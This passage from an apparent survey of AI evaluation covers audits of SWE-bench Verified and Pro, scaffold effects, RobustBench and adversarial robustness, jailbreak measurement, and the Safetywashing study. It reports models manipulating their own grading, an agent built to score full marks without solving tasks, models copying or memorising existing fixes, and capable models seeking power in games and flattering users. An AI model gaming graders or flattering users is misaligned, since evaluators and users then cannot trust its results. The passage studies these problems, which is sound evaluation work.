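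In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one issue reported that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs ignored the programs' type labels. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix failed if it used a different name. In another 26, the tests covered more than the description. One project had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once, but the task described only one. The remaining seven had assorted faults.

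The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied it to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not recheck the other 362. Even this minimum is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. Because the audit focused on problems the model often failed, it could find tests that reject good patches but would mostly miss tests that accept bad ones.

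OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. On the Open LLM Leaderboard it had spread through fine-tuning data, but here it came from the original training data, because SWE-bench's projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution to each task and 15 turns to get the same details from three other models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original fix or description for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce the exact change and its line numbers from only a task's ID.

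OpenAI gave examples of memorization but no rate, so nobody can tell from its audit how much memorization contributed to a given score. The flawed problems allow a rough check. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, replied to OpenAI on Hacker News that an Anthropic model had since reached 93.9%. That model failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. However, in one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved, its written reasoning mentioned that a required parameter, which the issue did not ask for, had been added around a particular version of the software.

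Press accepted that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, but said that anyone below that score still had room to improve. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's makers had put the saturation point at 87 to 95%. Press's argument addresses the complaint that scores had stopped rising, but not the complaint about memorization, since a model can also go from 80% to 94% by memorizing more.

### SWE-bench Pro

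OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. To keep the tasks out of training data, Scale chose public projects whose licences may deter companies from training on their code, because anyone who distributes a modified version must share it on the same terms. Scale also bought access to start-ups' private code for a separate subset. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people rewrote the task descriptions and listed the requirements. The top models scored about 23% at first.

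Eight months later the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI audited Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. For each one, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, while five engineers formed their own judgement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation.

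| | Verified, February 2026 | Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 by agents and researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Most of Pro's faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and incomplete task descriptions. This audit also looked for tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, and found them in 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Errors in the tests therefore pushed scores both up and down. The leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, which is more than the number of sound tasks. It must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count of broken tasks and 105 by the higher, and lax tests can explain only some of these.

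OpenAI ran both audits itself, on leaderboards where its own models competed. It published its conclusions and a few examples but not its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out, so outsiders can't check the counts. The Decoder suggested a possible motive for the first withdrawal, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open models, look better than they are. But OpenAI's evidence implicated its own models, and after the second audit it retracted advice it had given five months earlier.

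OpenAI's findings have some outside support. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* had checked the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That estimate leaves out lax tests, and without them OpenAI's two counts are roughly 23% and 25%, close to the top of the range. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

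### What the scaffold adds

A language model only produces text, so to repair software it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and returns the results. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. The scaffold affected scores more than any other choice in setting up the test.

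Leads at the top are far smaller. The blog post *State of Benchmarks* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, GPT-5.2 at 80.0% and Gemini 3 Flash at 78.0%. The gap between the first two is four or five tasks out of 500, compared with 55 tasks for a difference of 11 points. A single score near 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points from chance.

The choice of scaffold can change how models rank, because the same change to a scaffold can help one model more than another and companies can tune scaffolds to their own models. Suppose model A scores 80% in its maker's scaffold and 72% in a standard one, while model B scores 78% and 75%. A leads by two points in the companies' announcements and trails by three when both use the standard scaffold. A small lead between results from different scaffolds therefore can't show which model is better, and at most compares two products, each a model with its software.

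Running every model in the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but it may not show what a model can do at its best. The Center for AI Safety chose a single scaffold for its dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Epoch AI runs its own simple scaffold and also tests some commercial ones. When it upgraded the simple scaffold and other settings in February 2026, scores improved significantly, and its main chart now leaves out the earlier results (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*).

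Companies have also run different numbers of tasks, because some would not work on their machines. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This probably has little effect on scores. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculated that this changed one model's score by 0.1 points.

### Full marks without solving a task

An agent benchmark can also fail because of its grading software. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, reported that an automated agent had achieved perfect or near-perfect scores on six of eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last, according to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

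The team built its agent to collect points without doing the work. The result shows that an agent could fool the grading, but not that any company got its published score this way. However, Buntz also cites a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that some models had manipulated their own grading, and had done so in every attempt on certain tasks.

New questions can fix contamination, but a faulty grader will give full marks on those too. Some cases fall between these two problems. For example, the developers of IQuest-Coder, a small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, had left each project's later history in the test environment. The model read the fixes there, without memorising answers or tampering with the grading (The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*). Epoch AI deletes the later history and cuts off the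 internet to prevent this. Scale had to change another of its coding tests in July 2026 after newer models began looking up existing fixes, according to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*.

A model can also pass the tests legitimately and still be less useful than its score suggests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain projects in Verified reviewed patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. They also reviewed the original human repairs, which gave a rough gauge of how strict they were. The maintainers would have turned down many patches that had passed every test. The review covered only three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 problems, but METR found that the models' pass rates on these were typical of the whole set. Secret questions and a secure grader would not correct this, because the tests measure whether code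 works, and maintainers also care whether they want it in their project.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed a rule for all of these problems: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would publish with it

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed,
- which unstated details the tests require,
- what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains,
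- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. Someone reading a sales presentation that advertises 70% on Verified would then also learn that some tasks had leaked and that OpenAI no longer trusted the test.

Reviewing benchmark tasks by hand is expensive. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 tasks, and few university groups could pay for those 1,430 reviews. AI agents may make this cheaper, since OpenAI's agents found most of the broken tasks that its engineers found, but a company would then be using its own models to decide which tests of those models are fair.

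A full trail also conflicts with secrecy. Publishing the hidden requirements of each task would give future models the answers, so a benchmark that depends on private questions could publish only totals. An outside reviewer could inspect the tasks in confidence, but readers would have to trust the reviewer. Secrecy is a weak objection for benchmarks such as Verified, whose tests are already public.

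Disclosure may also change very little. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 release that its checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. Both companies still published the scores. A second score on clean tasks would be harder to ignore than a footnote, because readers would see two different numbers side by side.

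Press recommends continually building new benchmarks because he thinks all of them eventually saturate. SWE-bench Pro shows that replacing benchmarks is not enough. It was newer, harder and designed to resist contamination, but OpenAI stopped recommending it after five months. Auditing it before adoption would have taken less work than moving the industry to a test with the same faults.

### How companies and index makers report coding scores now

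Companies have begun to report scores on tests that nobody else can run. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, but did not disclose the tasks or how it had checked them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, announced a model and reported its scores on the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but Ganhotra objects that no outsider can verify the results.

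Artificial Analysis ranks pairs of model and scaffold in its Coding Agent Index, where Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex shared first place in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Scores also depend on how much reasoning the user pays for. On another company's programming test, Opus 5 scored 76.7% at its lowest setting and 89.8% at "high", then slightly less at the two most expensive settings. A score reported without the scaffold and reasoning setting therefore omits much of what produced it. Epoch AI still shows results for SWE-bench Verified but labels the benchmark "Flawed".

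In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its general index so that private tasks or hidden answers make up 60% of the weight (ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026)). Coding counts for a quarter of the index, and most of that comes from FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 tasks from real open-source projects. Patches are scored on whether the projects' maintainers would accept them, including whether they change more than necessary and fit the style of the existing code. A single serious fault gives a score of zero. The best model with downloadable weights scored 28%.

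This addresses METR's criticism, but the benchmark's maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent. The rebuilt index widened the gap between the leading model and the best open one from 3 points to 12. ITHome attributes this to the removal of scores that developers had inflated by training for public questions. That may be part of the explanation, but the index also gives much more weight to long agent tasks than before, and open models may be worse at those.

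## RobustBench and research on adversarial robustness

For years, each team that tried to protect image classifiers from deliberate manipulation tested its own defence, and weak tests made poor defences look effective. This problem was worse than the one with SWE-bench, whose tests sometimes accept a repair that doesn't work. RobustBench, a leaderboard that opened in 2020, tests all the defences in the same way.

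An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Two photographs of a horse may look identical to a person while a classifier labels one a horse and the other a truck. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer despite such changes. It counts as a safety property because some systems are exposed to people who want them to fail.

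A threat model sets out what the attacker knows and is allowed to change. RobustBench's largest ranking uses CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs, which has ten categories. The attacker knows everything about the model and may alter every pixel. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move it by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the model f is robust on an image x with the correct label y when

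f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 at every position i

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack alters them. The leading model classifies 9,368 of the 10,000 test images correctly when they are unaltered and 7,371 under attack.

Nobody can try every possible change to an image, so researchers run attacks, which are programs that search for a change that makes the model misclassify it. They then count the images on which the search fails. This count is an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a better search might still succeed. Researchers who test their own defence with weak attacks therefore get a higher score.

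### Defences that failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined the nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made them look more secure than they were.

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, although all 13 papers had tried to include such tests. The 13 were chosen to illustrate a range of methods and are not a random sample, so the count doesn't show what share of all defences would fail.

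Reviewers had accepted these papers based on robustness figures that the authors had measured themselves, and outsiders had little reason to check those figures. The website RobustML collected claims and invited others to test them, but few people did. Two competitions at NeurIPS had closing dates, so they could compare only the defences available at the time.

### One examination for everyone

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a leaderboard whose maintainers run the same evaluation on every model. The evaluation, AutoAttack, consists of four automatic attacks that need no adjustment for individual models. Each attack works on the images that the previous ones failed to make the model misclassify. Entrants must publish a paper about their model and share the model with the maintainers, who mark the entry as unverified until they receive it. More than 80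 of the models were soon free to download, so anyone could attack them.

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that good tests of a defence can't be automated, and a fixed evaluation may also lead researchers to design defences that resist AutoAttack and little else. RobustBench addresses these problems in three ways. It excludes some kinds of model on which automatic attacks are unreliable, such as those whose outputs vary at random. Its software prints a warning when a result looks doubtful, and the maintainers then test the model further. It also invites outsiders to attack the entries, and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

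One defence shows why the extra checks are useful. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a further test reduced it to 7.4%.

In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, outside checks had lowered the scores of only four of the 98 defended models by more than one point. Three of those four were add-ons to existing models. Another add-on dropped on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories. The table compares each of the four add-ons with the model it modified.

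| Add-on | Original model | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, after outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each add-on seemed to improve the original model but ended up below it after outside checks. Those checks may have been tougher on the add-ons than on the originals, so the table doesn't prove that the add-ons did harm. But the first add-on would have held the CIFAR-10 record if RobustBench had relied on AutoAttack alone.

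Corrections on a website don't always reach the literature. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gave 75.28% as the result of the most robust model, although *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) had listed the right model in first place a month earlier.

### From 44% to 74%

The best CIFAR-10 score rose by almost 30 points in six years. The table below lists the main steps, with each model's current RobustBench accuracy, which may differ from the figure first claimed. The network column gives the model's number of layers and its width relative to a basic design.

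| Year | Robust accuracy | Network | Images added to the original training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 34 layers, width 10 | None |
| 2019 | 53.08% | 34 layers, width 10 | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 28 layers, width 10 | Unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 70 layers, width 16 | Extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 70 layers, width 16 | Extra photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 70 layers, width 16, modified | 50 million synthetic images |
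| 2024 | 73.71% | 94 layers, width 16 | 300 million synthetic images |

All of these models use adversarial training, the method used for the 2018 entry. At each training step, a program alters the images to make the model mislabel them, and the model then learns to label the altered images correctly. With the usual ten rounds of alteration, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

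The first jump, of nine points, came from a new training objective that balanced ordinary accuracy against robustness, using a network of the same size and the same data. The best model without added images now reaches 58.09%, so methods that used only the original data account for about 14 of the 30 points, including any gains from larger networks. The other 16 appear only in models with added images.

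The gap between results with and without extra images has widened since 2020. That year, Gowal and others reported 57.14% for a 70-layer network without extra images and 65.87% with them. By 2024 the best result without extra images was less than a point higher, while the best result with them had risen by nearly eight points. Larger networks helped mostly when they were trained with extra images. In the 2020 paper, the 70-layer network beat a much smaller one by three points when both had extra images, but without them it beat a 34-layer network of width 20 by only 0.3 points.

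In controlled experiments for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying their design choices. Synthetic data, the training objective and the number of parameters were the best predictors of robust accuracy. They estimate that robust accuracy grows with compute raised to the power 0.01, so a tenfold increase in compute would lift a model from 60% to only about 61.4%. They also had trouble reproducing some of the leading techniques exactly. Three of these researchers had helped to create RobustBench.

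Data and ideas overlap, since somebody had to think of training on synthetic images. Better planning also contributed to the 2024 record. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how best to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Using these estimates, they beat the earlier record of 70.69% by almost a percentage point with the same training compute and a model less than a third of the size. With more compute, they reached 73.71%.

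RobustBench's "extra data" column counts only outside data, so it lists the record model as using none, although it was trained on 300 million synthetic images. A note under the paper's title gives the number of synthetic images.

### What the ranking rewarded

Before 2020, a defence could get into a leading conference with a robustness figure that nobody else had checked. Four of the models at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 ranking, two of them from papers at major conferences, have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, about the same as a model with no defence. RobustBench made such failures visible, but usually after the papers had been published.

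Afterwards the highest ranks went to one family of methods, trained with growing computing budgets. Croce and colleagues noted early on that the best entries were still improved versions of the 2018 approach, and acknowledged that their exclusions could bias the leaderboard. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that the best models often came from industrial laboratories with large computing budgets. The April 2026 ranking has no entry from after 2024, though papers continue to appear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses the 8/255 limit and AutoAttack, but it reports gains over ordinary versions of standard networks, where a small team can still show an improvement.

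The ranking also doesn't reflect the ordinary accuracy lost in making models robust. Bunzel compared the ordinary accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the defended models were on average 12 points below the best undefended model and 7.6 points below an undefended model of the same or a similar design. The second comparison is fairer because the best undefended model has other advantages, but about half of the matches across the whole study were only approximate. The loss has shrunk over time. The 2018 model classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly and the 2024 record holder 93.7%, against 94.8% for the smaller undefended model that RobustBench lists for comparison. A user who rarely faces attacks might still prefer the sixth-ranked model, which has 95.2% ordinary and 69.7% robust accuracy.

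### Small pixel changes as a target

Some critics think the ranking measured the wrong thing. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a real situation that resembles it, and they call an honest attempt at this the bare minimum. It is hard to find such an example for the rule of eight steps per pixel, because somebody who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or choose another picture, and has no reason to keep every pixel almost unchanged.

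"RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark" calls resistance to small input changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and warns that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. A model meant to see as people do needs this resistance, because such changes don't fool people. For a company defending a filter, however, cropped and edited images may be the more urgent problem.

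The defence of the narrow target is that researchers needed a problem with a clear definition of success. They knew it was a simplification, but it was hard enough to drive progress, and it let them compare methods. Croce and colleagues found some evidence of wider benefits, as models with higher robust accuracy also did better on images with natural damage and on photographs from other sources. Some of this improvement may come from extra training data, which improves ordinary accuracy as well. The same models tended to be underconfident, and many were worse at detecting images that belonged to none of their categories.

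RobustBench chose its limits on image changes so that the correct label would stay the same, but this does not always hold. Bartoldson and colleagues tested it on the 2,629 altered images that their record model had got wrong. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the images, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer matched their original labels. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the model.

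If people classified all the other images correctly, they would average about 90% on the whole test. The researchers' scaling formulas independently predict that models will also level off near 90%. The human estimate comes from a very small panel of three team members, but a ceiling of this kind resembles the one that wrong labels put on ImageNet scores. Leaving out the 727 images raises the record model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Even then, reaching human level with current methods would take around 10³⁰ calculations, roughly a billion times what the record model used.

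### Whether the approach carries over to language models

Most of the field has moved on to language models, where the usual concern is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something it is supposed to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the features that made the image problem measurable are missing here. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had worked on the 2020 re-examination of defences. They see three main difficulties:

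- **Defining the problem:** a wrong label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no natural equivalent of the eight-step limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt.
- **Finding the worst case:** automatic attacks on image models beat human attackers. On language models people still do better, so a fixed automatic evaluation like AutoAttack would miss many failures.
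- **Comparing results:** researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams may not be testing the same system.

A defence can also get a perfect robustness score by refusing every request, so an evaluation has to measure usefulness too, which is much harder for a chatbot than for a classifier with ten categories.

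Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. One is that the field has turned from toy problems to real ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent, because a model only has to avoid certain answers, whereas an image classifier has to give the right one. A third is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say that the worst case has barely improved. Their title overstates their argument, because if nobody can measure progress reliably, nobody can be sure that there has been none.

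Other researchers have asked whether larger models or more computing would help. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, later revised to include work from 2025), more data and larger models make image classifiers more robust without solving the problem, while the evidence for language models is mixed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports, mostly from smaller models that handle text and images, that better performance on ordinary inputs doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. It suggests that extra computing when a model answers can help if training has prepared the model to use it. It recommends adversarial training mainly for models with security uses, because such training can harm ordinary performance.

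Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they aim to expose a real weakness or to advance scientific understanding. Showing that somebody can manipulate a widely used model is valuable even without a precise measure of harm. For scientific work they recommend narrow, formal problems, like limited changes to an image's pixels, and give jailbreaks that may only add a prefix of fixed length as a possible example. Few researchers have adopted such limits, and a ranking built on them would again face the objection that real attackers don't follow the rules.

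## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

RobustBench ranks image classifiers on adversarial robustness, which ordinary progress doesn't automatically improve, since defended models do worse than undefended ones on unaltered images. Scores on many safety benchmarks for language models, however, may rise with general capability, meaning broad knowledge and reasoning. A new model that repeats fewer falsehoods than its predecessor may be more honest, or it may simply know more. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on dozens of safety benchmarks follow general capability. They define "safetywashing" as passing off gains in capability as progress on safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and some had helped create benchmarks they tested.

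### The capabilities component

The method has three steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve general benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominates merely because its scores are more spread out.
2. Find the weighted sum of the twelve columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and Ren and colleagues call it the capabilities component. Each model's sum is its capabilities score.
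3. Express each safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. Then rank the models by safety and by capabilities score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The capabilities score of model i is Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ, where Bᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on test j, wⱼ is the weight of that test, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

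The researchers analysed 27 open base models, which had learned only to continue text, separately from 26 open chat models, which had further training to follow instructions. The component accounted for 78.3% of the variation between base models and 70.8% of that between chat models. Among the base models, the capabilities score based on this component had a correlation of 0.965 with the estimated computation used in training.

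The rank correlation in the third step is Spearman's, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Take five models, with rank 1 for the weakest or least safe and rank 5 for the strongest or safest:

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
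| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

For n models without ties, with rank differences d, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On this benchmark, ranking the models by capability gives almost the same order as ranking them by safety score.

Five models are too few to conclude much. Of the 120 possible ways to rank them by safety, five give a correlation of at least 0.9, so an unrelated benchmark would reach that about 4% of the time. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone takes the correlation beyond 0.4 in either direction about one time in twenty. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gains. The same ranking gives a ρ of 0.9 whether the safety scores run from 20% to 95% or from 80.0% to 80.4%. Ren and colleagues also looked at how steeply each safety score rises with capability, because a company can't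 advertise a gain of a fraction of a point.

### Which benchmarks followed capability

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they give a correlation of about 0.82 between the maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The table gives their main results for the chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation |
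|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | Good answers in longer conversations, as graded by a language model | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 0.62 |
| Supervising stronger models | GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 |
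| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right or wrong | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| | Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the passage doesn't contain the answer | −0.37 |
| | BBQ, disambiguated | Answering correctly when it does | 0.77 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
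| | Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Calibration | Brier score | Confidence that matches the outcomes | 0.96 |
| | RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches the success rate | 0.20 |
| Robustness | ANLI | Inference questions chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| | Human-written jailbreaks | Not giving in to them | −0.31 |
| Misuse | WMDP, biology | Not knowing facts useful for making weapons | −0.88 |

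The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, not with the component. Overall, around half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely.

TruthfulQA behaved like a knowledge test. Some of its questions had also leaked into the training data of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. MATH, one of the twelve benchmarks that define the capability component, has a correlation of only 0.62 with it. But the TruthfulQA result depends on the scoring method. When chat models wrote their own answers, the share of true answers had a correlation of only 0.33 with capability, while a score that also required answers to be informative had a correlation of 0.73. A weak model can be as truthful as a strong one by replying "I have no comment."

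In ethics, more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they also sought more power in games and flattered users more. Ren and colleagues are cautious in distinguishing moral knowledge from behaviour, because their broader criticism is that researchers sort benchmarks by plausible argument instead of measuring them.

Calibration has the clearest explanation. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score measures the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, and it breaks down into two parts:

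Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. A lower score is better. Suppose model A always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B always claims 99% and is right 90% of the time, so its score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. B scores better, although A's confidence is exactly right and B's is nine points too high. RMS calibration error leaves out the second term, which rewards accuracy. Using RMS calibration error encourages a model to know when it is likely to be wrong, which penalties for wrong answers are also meant to do.

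Scores on older robustness tests for language models also correlated with capability. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to questions from GLUE, but its correlation with capability was 0.66, close to the 0.62 for the original questions. Correlations for jailbreak tests were low or negative. Tests of rule-following fell in between, with correlations of 0.58 for simple instructions that a program can check, 0.42 for basic rules in short scenarios, and 0.16 when a user tried to trick the model into breaking the rules.

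The researchers found the same pattern in dozens of image classifiers. Accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a 0.98 correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Resistance to deliberate changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the limit in RobustBench's largest ranking, had a −0.42 correlation with ImageNet accuracy.

The misuse result follows from how the researchers score WMDP, a test of knowledge about biological, chemical and computer weapons. They count knowledge against the model. Ren and colleagues consider the test safe from safetywashing because larger models do worse on it. But a correlation of −0.88 with capability is as strong as one of 0.88, so ranking models by WMDP nearly reverses their capability ranking. The test is more useful for evaluating methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model and leave the rest.

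### Why a rising score is tempting

Suppose one team spends a year on a training method that makes models more truthful, and another trains a model ten times larger. Both can report a better score on TruthfulQA. The larger model also writes better code and attracts more customers, so a company has a commercial reason to build it anyway and can then present the TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. The first team's result is more useful for safety, but a table of scores doesn't show this.

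One remedy is to apply a new method to the same model and compare the scores before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that such practices last once a benchmark becomes popular. Early tests of image classifiers on blurred or damaged pictures used measures that controlled for a model's general ability, but later work moved to measures that follow capability more closely. Developers have also ignored a benchmark's intended use. BBQ included questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported higher scores on the clear ones as a safety result for its Gemma models.

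The researchers recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report how closely scores track capability and look for properties that scaling doesn't improve. They also recommend that developers claim a model is safer only when safety has improved by more than capability would explain. Some of the researchers had a stake in both the good and the bad results. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, had led the work on ETHICS, which did badly, and helped create HarmBench, the set of harmful requests used in the jailbreak tests, which did well.

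### When capability does make models safer

Someone who asks a model about a medicine is better off with a true answer, whether it comes from safety research or from greater general capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers should leave such problems to the companies that are scaling up models anyway, and that greater capability also raises other risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the second point with GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is more coherent and knows more, but people may judge it less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

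The first answer is a forecast that holds only if the trend continues. A benchmark can also be useful despite a high correlation with capability. At a correlation of 0.81, capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in TruthfulQA ranks, and the rest can still show that one model is more truthful than others of equal ability. In the five-model example, C is safer than expected from its capability rank. Reporting that difference would be more informative than dropping the benchmark.

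Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, made this kind of adjustment for benchmarks that test AI agents by removing the part of each ranking that MMLU and GPQA scores could predict. Among 19 models, resistance to harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so the correlation doesn't establish safety in general, but it shows that a safety score can contain something that tests of general capability miss. They also found that models of similar capability from different companies had different safety scores.

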